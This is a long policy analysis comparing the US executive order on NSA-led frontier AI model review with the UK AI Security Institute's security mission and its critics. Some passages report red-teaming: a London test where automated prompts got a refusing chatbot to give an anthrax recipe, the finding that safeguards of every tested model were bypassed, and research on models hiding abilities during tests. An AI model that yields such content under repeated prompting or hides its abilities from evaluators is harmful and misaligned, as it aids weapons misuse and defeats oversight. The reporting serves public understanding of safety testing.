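The arrangement followed a dispute inside the government. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Plans at the time suggested that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office had also discussed a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The June order does not include that framework.

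The main change between the May draft, which the White House shelved, and the June order was a shorter review. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reported that the draft allowed 90 days and the signed version 30. The shorter review helps companies, which lose sales while a finished model waits. But testers would struggle to finish a human uplift study in a month, though they could run automated hacking tasks many times. Defenders also have less time for repairs.

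Commerce lost the argument over cyber testing, at least on paper, though it kept its voluntary agreements with developers.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House met its own deadline for the framework. On August 3 an official said that it was complete and that talks with industry about next steps were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order made the benchmark and the threshold secret. It did not classify the framework, which sets the terms on which companies hand over their models, but officials kept it private anyway. The official told Axios that the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

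On August 4 White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source (not available for anyone to download and modify), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The definition looks broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, but without the framework's text nobody outside can tell whether NSA may now consider other dangers.

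The sources also said the government would keep each model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers get, but the developer would have little time to fix what they found. Employees would have limited access during the review, which Nolan took to mean the company's own staff. If so, the review would restrict how a developer uses its unreleased model internally, an unusually strong condition for a voluntary program.

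The order's trusted partners remain unidentified. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether they might include foreign governments, and British officials did not respond to its questions. UK AISI has tested American models for years and might reasonably want to know whether it can still do so before their release.

Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But there is little public information on whether companies have handed over models. On August 27, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with developers were taking place. Defense One noted that he named no companies, did not disclose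 whether any had given NSA an unreleased model, and did not establish that the program was fully operational.

The government was already reviewing models one at a time before the framework existed. According to Forlini, officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Companies evidently cooperate when the government asks, but it is hard to say how much the framework has added.

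Several critics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire, who studies technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling". Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her complaint goes further than McGuire's, because publishing the framework would resolve his objection to the secrecy but leave NSA in charge.

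Companies that missed the briefing may stay out of the program because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The White House could solve this by briefing more companies, and it said it was talking to many.

### CAISI under the order

No public document assigns CAISI a task in the new system. Its parent, NIST, had to be consulted about the benchmark. CAISI's staff may also be among the officials who review models, since Axios's sources described a group rather than a single agency. The clearest sources of CAISI's work are still its agreements with developers and the TRAINS taskforce.

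Trump signed the order at about the time CAISI stopped publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, noted in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that reports of the halt came soon after the signing. The timing is suggestive, but it does not prove that the order caused the halt. An administration that preferred secret testing might well have made both decisions for the same reason.

Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's account from November 2026, cites former officials who say the administration recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If the account is right, CAISI could be supplying evidence for decisions about models without having any public role in them. Critics quoted there feared that political staff might tone down or alter CAISI's findings.

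### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. The force's task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. An intelligence official now coordinates AI policy across the government, as supporters of a security lead would like.

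It is much less clear that the Force has any say over testing. Public accounts name Clayton but do not list the other members, and they describe no power to choose tests, see results or delay a release. On November 5 the Justice Department started its own Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from Clayton's. It deals with foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, and it works with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

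The Force's dealings with companies have so far concerned a different kind of check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. In early December, US officials met company representatives to discuss next steps. iDNES.cz reports that the companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want the independent board that will judge compliance to meet by January 31, 2027. Because the companies would hire the auditors, the accord as reported gives neither NSA nor CAISI a part in this work. If Clayton's group wanted authority over government tests, it would have to get it some other way.

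### Research centers as outside assessors

The most detailed proposal for repairing the order came from Mingyan Liu in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a memo the Federation of American Scientists published on October 9, 2026. Liu accepts that security agencies should make the final decision. But Liu objects that NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

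NSA might label a model especially dangerous when it is not, which would waste the developer's time and the government's money, or it might miss a dangerous one. Companies cannot examine the test or check that NSA treats competitors alike, and Liu expects some to decide that volunteering is not worth the trouble.

Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centers. These nonprofit research organizations, usually run by a university or another nonprofit, work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four: MITRE's national security center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with clearances. Their agreements limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

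The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* page, which also carries the memo, describes the steps. The three departments would write the secret benchmark as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a center, and the developer would give that center direct access. The center's staff would test the model in an isolated environment, keep complete logs and report in secret whether it exceeded each threshold, fell short of it or could not be placed above or below it. The NSA director would then use the report to decide. Liu borrows the design from the government's security program for cloud computing, in which independent assessors examine a service and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

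Liu estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for roughly 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. The first year would cost 3 to 7.5 times CAISI's annual budget.

The memo rejects giving CAISI the job, partly because CAISI has too little money to test so many models within 30 days. That reason is weak, because the centers would need new money too, and the same sum would transform CAISI. Liu's other reason is better. The order keeps authority among agencies that work in secret, and they are unlikely to give it to a public-facing body. Another proposal from the same organization, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new research center under Commerce, so the government could use such a center without using the Pentagon's.

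Liu would still give NIST one task, writing public criteria for trusted partners after taking comments. A partner would have to show what it would do with early access, protect the model, log its use, and bring a security benefit proportionate to the commercial advantage. Liu cites a 2021 CISA partnership with industry that never published clear rules for joining. Its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later urged it to explain how others could join. The criteria would cost about $2.5 million and would be worth having even if the government never hired an outside assessor.

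The centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Agencies with a role under the order sponsor all four, and a center that regularly contradicted its sponsor might worry about getting its next assignment. Liu concedes that the centers are not perfectly insulated. The centers would probably catch technical errors, such as a test that failed because of a broken tool, but they would be a weaker check on an NSA director who wanted a particular answer. Their reports would also be secret, so the public would not learn of any disagreement. The check would be stronger if the director had to explain any departure from a center's finding to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

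### How defenders of the order can reply

Defenders can point to the order itself, under which NSA writes the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and the NSA director must consult several other officials before labeling a model. They can add that it is normal for one agency to write a standard and apply it, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. That comparison is limited, because a drug company can read the rules and challenge a decision, whereas an AI developer may see neither the test nor its score.

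They can also argue that a wrong label does little harm. Under the order, it only triggers a request for access, which the company can turn down. This is the best reply to Liu's worry about models that NSA labels unnecessarily, but it is less convincing to a company that watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market in June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". Nothing in the public record shows that officials have punished a company for declining a review, so his charge remains a prediction.

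The short time limit favors keeping security agencies in the lead. A research center would need a contract, a copy of the model and a briefing before it could start, all within a 30-day limit that Trump's advisers had already cut from 90. But the centers would replace NSA's testers instead of repeating their work, and the Pentagon could sign the contracts before any model arrived.

Defenders of the secrecy have a good reason to withhold the benchmark, since a developer who knew the exact pass mark could train a model to score just below it. That does not explain why the framework is secret, because its rules about storage, confidentiality and the choice of partners would be of little use to a hacker, and the White House does not claim that they are classified. A Semafor columnist gave a more charitable explanation: there is not yet much to hide because the government is still working out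 how to judge these systems. If so, officials could publish a short provisional version and revise it.

The agencies can also inform the public without releasing their evidence. On December 2, 2026, NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies had examined the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not identify the affected systems, and naming them might have shown attackers where to look. Supporters want the arrangement to work roughly this way, giving banks and hospitals a useful warning without helping criminals, though readers have to take the agencies' reassurance on trust.

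The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. A company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can take back an open one once people have downloaded it, so early testing matters most for open models. Yet on the day the White House told developers that it would leave such models out, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials may reason that Chinese developers would never submit their models and that a review would only slow American ones. But a voluntary review would let American developers of open models decide whether it was worth a month's delay, and the framework, as Axios's sources describe it, doesn't give them that choice.

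## The case for giving a civilian institute a security mission

The British government has given civilian scientists the job of testing both open and closed models. UK AISI has its own researchers, budget and testing software, and since February 2025 ministers have described national security as its central concern. It works with the agencies that collect intelligence and buy weapons, but does neither itself.

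Supporters of this arrangement want scientists to be employed by a civilian institute and do work for security agencies. Intelligence analysts and weapons experts would tell the institute which threats worry them, and its staff would test whether a model makes those threats worse. The two sides would work together every day, so the institute would not have to assemble a new group of experts for each test.

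Hiring is easier for a civilian institute, because an AI researcher who would never apply to a spy agency may accept a government job that allows open publication and an academic post. When the British team was starting up in 2023, Yarin Gal agreed to become its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Publishing also improves the work, because outside scientists can only find mistakes in methods they can read about. But publishing and serving the security agencies are harder to do in one institute, because the same managers have to decide what to publish and what only the security services may see, and they need the good opinion of both audiences.

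### How security officials came to advise a civilian team

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. By September his government had a team in the technology ministry. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) described the team as "a start-up inside government".

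The Taskforce announced an advisory board of seven people. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser Matt Collins, and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, explained that several risks from frontier models touched on national security. The other four members were two AI researchers, a family doctor who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit. Nobody on the first board came from Dstl or the armed forces, although Collins's job covered defense.

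The security officials advised the Taskforce but did not run it. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, and the department's ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's work. This line of responsibility made it a civilian body. The board's advice does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell how much the security officials on it influenced the choice of tests.

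The early plans went beyond security. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, was due to lend the Taskforce two people to help develop "social evaluations" of models. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary who launched the institute that November, called it the first state-backed organization to focus on advanced AI safety "for the public interest", according to SC Media UK's report on the name change. The institute's first priorities, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, were to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety and help others exchange information.

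### Why ministers replaced "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, a later Technology Secretary, announced the new name in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He argued that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias.

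Kyle also argued that the danger had grown. In 2024, models had for the first time matched people with doctorates on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. He also expected research on the worst risks to encourage wider use of AI, because businesses will only use it if they trust it.

Officials presented the new name as both a fresh start and a continuation. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the beginning. The claim of continuity is mostly right, since the tests of April 2024 had already covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. But Donelan's earlier description was broad enough to include harms that involve no attacker, such as unfair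 treatment by a biased system. *AI Security Institute*, Kyle's 2025 written statement to Parliament, assigned bias to other parts of his department.

The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and Kyle publicly named Dstl as a partner. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". He said the government could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. The British have been more secretive about such results than the Americans, since CAISI has published its report on DeepSeek's models.

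Kyle warned that AI systems could cause harm without any malicious user and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The institute therefore still studies these dangers, although the security services might not have asked it to and a narrower reading of "security" would exclude them.

### What the partners contribute

The National Cyber Security Centre has the clearest role in testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute's staff work with the centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify attacks that AI could make much more harmful. They then define the skills a model would need for each attack and write tasks to test those skills, some about as hard as a cybersecurity expert's work. The agenda reports more than 80 automated tests. Specialists in hacking and AI also work with models directly to elicit their best performance.

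Officials have therefore confirmed that the centre helps choose the threats. Since the centre belongs to GCHQ, it is reasonable to infer that it also shares secret knowledge of how hostile states break into networks, but this is not stated in the agenda. In October 2026 the centre and UK AISI were working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials fear that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies they normally prepare for.

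The work on crime is easier to follow because the institute has published part of its method. Its staff and unnamed government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and others that could have had an innocent purpose. One asked how to embezzle money from a company without the auditors noticing. Staff reworded the requests into a large set, put them to a variety of models and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies suggests the developer has not trained the model well enough to refuse.

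The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, asked one question at a time, and measured whether a model complied. They did not measure how much a criminal would gain from the answer. The Home Office, the police and security agencies help the institute work out how criminals might use AI. The Home Office probably helped write the requests too, but the agenda does not name the departments that did.

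Dstl is the most important partner for relations with the armed forces, but its role is the least publicly documented. At Munich, Kyle said Dstl would help the institute assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier models, meaning scientific skills that could be used for good or harm. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the two organizations "collaborate closely" on this. Either they were already working together before the announcement, or the letter made a new partnership sound more settled than it was.

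Later official accounts add little. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that "defence science agencies", which it does not name, work closely with UK AISI to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. The research agenda names Dstl as a partner but omits details of the dual-use science work, where Dstl's help would matter most.

In a test that reporters watched in London in May 2026, four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. Someone then has to judge whether the recipe would work, and Dstl's scientists at Porton Down would be well placed to do so. They could also write questions or repeat a step in a secure laboratory. These guesses about Dstl's help are based on its known expertise, and no official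 account confirms them.

Neither UK AISI nor the Ministry of Defence, including Dstl, appears to have published a cooperation agreement between them, a joint paper or an account of a joint exercise. Secrecy could explain this, as it could for the American agencies in the TRAINS taskforce. But the US government published a list of the taskforce's first members, and one of the laboratories named the two people it sent. The British public has only ministers' statements that the partnership with Dstl is close.

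### The exercises of 2025

Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's director and a former senior AI official at GCHQ, gave the fullest account of the institute's work with security agencies in 2025. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists among the institute's achievements several exercises and briefings with "national security partners" and other parts of government. The exercises and briefings were meant to help officials plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. The review does not name the partners or give dates, scenarios or results.

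Exercises of this kind usually take place around a table. The organizers might tell officials that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers and is copying itself to other networks, and ask who has the authority to shut the networks down. UK AISI's scientists could tell the other participants whether a model could do this and what it might do next. An intelligence agency would find that useful even if it never saw the institute's test results.

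The Ministry of Defence may have taken part, since Beaumont's "across government" could include it, but he did not mention the ministry or Dstl. It is also unclear whether the exercises changed any plans. In November 2026, a real cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. No public account connects the government's response to the exercises.

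### Whether the published work changed

If the security mission had taken over the institute, its publications would probably have become fewer or narrower. There is little sign of either in the first two years. In December 2025 the institute released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing. Beaumont's review also mentions a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and research on whether models hide their abilities during tests. The institute also continued to release free testing software that governments, companies and academics use.

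Some of this work has little to do with weapons or hackers. The AI Security Institute says it began a partnership with the company ElevenLabs in February 2026 that covers the effects of AI voices on society. It also announced new grants from the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control and by then had £27 million. The institute's research agenda includes how AI might manipulate people and affect economic and social structures. Kyle's promise that the work would not change holds up fairly well, although comparing research subjects cannot show whether staff time shifted between them.

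The institute has also continued to publish uncomfortable conclusions. In late November 2026 its directors sent the prime minister a letter and posted it on the institute's website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and they said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments five months earlier, so the comparison favors the British arrangement.

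The AI Security Institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, The Star reports. It did publish results in its trends report comparing models with experts who have doctorates in chemistry and biology, but its staff chose the tasks behind those results from a larger set. There are good reasons to withhold the other tasks, but outsiders cannot check whether the selection was fair.

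A general warning about AI is also easier to publish than a finding that embarrasses a security partner. If the institute discovered that a model could defeat a system GCHQ had recommended to government departments, its managers might have good reasons to keep quiet until engineers had fixed the system, and they might be tempted to stay quiet afterwards. No such case is public, so the institute's independence from its security customers has not been publicly tested.

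### Whether an evaluation has served a defense decision

No public document appears to connect a UK AISI evaluation to a defense decision, such as the purchase or rejection of a model. Narayan, the AI minister, described the institute's role more modestly, telling Parliament in April 2026 that it was to build up evidence about risks and "inform government decision making".

In January, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related capabilities in AI models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed weapons risks, including defining thresholds for harm. The technology ministry did not set thresholds in other departments' areas. Narayan did not say whether the four departments had set any.

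In Britain, civilian scientists measure what a model can do, and other departments judge what level of capability is unacceptable. The American order on cyber testing gives both jobs to security agencies. The British arrangement protects the scientists from pressure to declare a model safe or unsafe, and it lets people who know the secret details of weapons programs set the limit. Its weakness is that four departments share the responsibility, and none has a publicly known duty to act on a result.

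Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, after Narayan gave that answer, and his government broke up the technology ministry. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The institute is still a civilian body, but it is now part of one of the four departments that manage weapons risks. It is unclear whether the people who test models remain separate from those who set the thresholds.

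The security mission probably gives the AI Security Institute more influence. In September 2026 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She can take findings straight to the people who write AI policy, though this doesn't show that the Ministry of Defence has used the institute's work.

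The ministry has reasons to want UK AISI to have a security mission. Luke Pollard, a defense minister, acknowledged in *National Security* (Pollard, 2026) that the concentration of AI development in a few foreign countries raises challenges for Britain, including how to get the capabilities it wants with enough assurance. The armed forces could learn about some weaknesses of foreign models from UK AISI's tests. But in March 2026, when Narayan described the government's plans for AI in defense, he placed them under the National Security Strategy and said only that the institute's work complemented them.

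### Money, access and the limits of the British example

UK AISI's record is the best evidence for this arrangement, but its success may not be due to the security mission. The institute had a research team and a program of model tests before it changed its name. Its government funding, £360 million by May 2026, is far larger than CAISI's. In October the government promised another £120 million, plus £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A purely scientific institute with this much money might have done nearly as well, and a security institute on CAISI's budget might have struggled.

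Access to models is a more serious limit. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. But Britain has no leading AI developer and no law that compels a company to share a model. In September the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that Britain regained access after 17 days.

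Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute disclosed in September that Anthropic had told it no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

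The dispute can support either side of the argument over a security mission. Close ties between the British and American intelligence services may have helped restore access, which would favor keeping the institute near them. But American officials may have been warier of a foreign institute that shares its results with its country's security services. Public reports do not show how the two governments settled the dispute.

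Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British companies learn to test AI systems and that it do more research on topics like how to verify developers' claims. They think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Other countries might accept that role more readily from a scientific body than from one whose stated purpose includes protecting British national security.

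Several governments have followed the British example. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security center the following year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. These accounts cover model testing and describe no formal role for defense ministries. They are evidence that the British institute's scientific work has appealed to other governments, but not that those governments have copied its links with the security services.

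## The case for keeping the two apart

Some critics object to the British institute's security links and want a civilian body that tests models on the public's behalf and has no part in military work. Several defense analysts want a similar division because they think that tests written with terrorists in mind give a commander very little information and that the Pentagon should write its own. The two groups disagree about much else, including how soon armed forces should use these models.

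### The fear for the civilian institute

When ministers renamed the UK institute in February 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published a statement by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She took the new partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of frontier models in defense. She warned that these models have security weaknesses and that an adversary can extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility of the institute investigating such risks, but feared that superficial checks would give military systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

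Khlaaf did not mention bias or ask the institute to end its work with Dstl. The distance she asked for was from AI companies, which is awkward for an institute that gets its models from them by agreement. Other critics supply the rest of the case for separation. No one critic seems to make the whole argument, but put together it runs like this:

1. An institute has limited staff and attention, so work for security partners displaces work on harms to the public, such as biased decisions.
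2. When a body known for safety works alongside the military, people will assume that the military's models are safe.
3. Defense work is secret, so the public cannot hold the institute to account for either problem.
4. A civilian institute should therefore stay out of defense work.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, makes the displacement argument most clearly. He was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias out of the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and he could not tell whether anyone else would take it on. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change disappointing, UKTN (2025) reported. But Birtwistle also called dealing with national security risks an essential duty of any government, in a fuller statement carried by UKAuthority.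 Because his complaint is about what the institute dropped, a well-funded tester of bias elsewhere in government would largely answer it, even if the partnership with Dstl continued.

The worry about lending a safety body's name has a more technical basis. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts from how engineers have long judged dangerous equipment. Society first decides how much risk it will accept for a particular use, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. At the strictest level the paper cites, a safety function may fail at most about once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

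AI researchers have borrowed words such as "safety" and "red-teaming" from defense testing, but their tests usually measure what a model can do, with no agreed limit on failure. A military official who manages risk might hear that a safety institute had red-teamed a model and reasonably conclude that it met the defense standard. Khlaaf and Myers West say that such systems would have only "a veneer of safety", and they count UK AISI among the bodies that rely on tests of general capability.

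They also argue that secrecy makes this harder to detect, because developers keep their methods confidential and armed forces classify how they use the product. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the campaign group Privacy International, raises a related concern about intelligence agencies. It describes their use of advanced AI as almost entirely secret and finds that many of the rules governments do write exempt them. The paper covers the agencies' own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about an institute that works with them.

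### Which harms lost a government tester

The UK institute's published work partly supports the critics. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that, before the name change, the institute had looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias when transport or emergency services used it, and had invited grant applications on these subjects. Meyer concluded from the announcement that the institute would stop monitoring societal risks and no longer appeared to be focusing on AI that escapes human control. Both conclusions proved too strong. The institute has since published a very large study of how AI persuades people, and in November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister about losing control of AI.

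Bias was the subject that was dropped. Kyle told Parliament that his department was handling it in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. Helping outside teams find remedies is useful, but it does not subject new frontier models to government bias tests before release. The government has since broken up Kyle's department, so the department that made the promise is no longer responsible for it.

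In the United States, the institute's model testing focused on cyberattack and on biological and chemical weapons both before and after its 2025 renaming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the institute dropped some of what it had asked of outside researchers. Earlier research agreements had encouraged partners to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age and wealth. B&T, an Australian trade magazine, citing Wired, reported that a new agreement issued in March 2025 instead asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" and dropped the development of tools for tracking misinformation. Genevieve Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, objected that "AI fairness" had also been removed from the skills expected of partners.

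NIST still gives bias some attention. In May 2026 it reorganized its AI consortium, which has grown to about 280 companies, universities and other bodies, into six groups, including one on bias and the limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security. But FedScoop noted that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bias group will test anything.

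It is much less clear that defense work pushed out work on bias. The US institute launched the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024, while its agreements still encouraged work on bias. The wording changed four months later, after a new president had ordered agencies to rid AI of "ideological bias". That looks like a political decision about bias rather than a result of defense work. Britain announced the two changes together, so their effects are hard to separate, but Meyer saw the renaming as part of an effort to align with Washington. The British institute's budget was also growing, so it is harder to argue that no money was left for bias work.

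Academic research narrowed in a similar way, though no partnership like the one with Dstl explains it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

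Part of that gap comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while that of safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore almost automatically count as ethics. Silva reasonably defends these definitions as the ones institutions now use, but that means the figures describe how the field divides its work. They can't show that discrimination is going unstudied, and they don't measure what government institutes do. They do suggest that an institute staffed by safety researchers might neglect bias even if it never worked with the military.

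### Secrecy and the civilian label

Critics have better evidence on secrecy. CAISI stopped publishing soon after the June 2026 executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter, who said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments while the government carried out the order. They also said the White House had instructed the center to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters confirmed from the site that the page disappeared within a week of the announcement, but could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

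If these accounts are right, publication shrank as security officials gained influence, as critics would expect. But CAISI was already a civilian body in a civilian department, and the instruction reportedly came from the White House, not the Pentagon. Cutting the center's ties to defense agencies would not have protected it, though a law requiring it to publish unclassified findings might have. The British institute, which has closer ties to intelligence officials, kept publishing.

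The risk that a military buyer will mistake a UK AISI evaluation for an endorsement remains hypothetical, since no such buyer is publicly known to have relied on one. The institute could guard against it with little effort by stating in each report that its results do not show whether a model is fit for military use.

Separation also has a drawback for the people who want it. If civilian scientists stay away from military AI, its evaluation falls to organizations that tell the public even less. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that in November 2026 experts urged the Pentagon's newly renamed AI office to share as much with the public as it had in the past. In Britain, War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the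 armed forces use AI, while the government plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. A civilian institute with cleared staff is one of the few candidates to provide the independent scrutiny that Khlaaf asked for.

### Why misuse tests need defense knowledge

Supporters of cooperation reply that a civilian institute cannot test for the worst dangers alone. This argument is nearly decisive for nuclear weapons, where the necessary data is secret, but weaker elsewhere. Scale AI found its own experts for DualChem, and skilled hackers work in private companies as well as at the NSA. Civilian specialists could write many of the chemistry and cyber tests, though not those that depend on secrets.

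Critics can accept this help and still keep most of their argument. Dstl's scientists could advise the institute on questions about anthrax while the institute declined to assess any system that the Ministry of Defence wanted to buy. The institute would then gain defense knowledge without endorsing defense systems. Dstl would have a reason to agree, since it needs to know whether chatbots make chemical and biological attacks more likely. This compromise would not fix the problem of secrecy, because the public still could not see the advice.

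### The military case for separate tests

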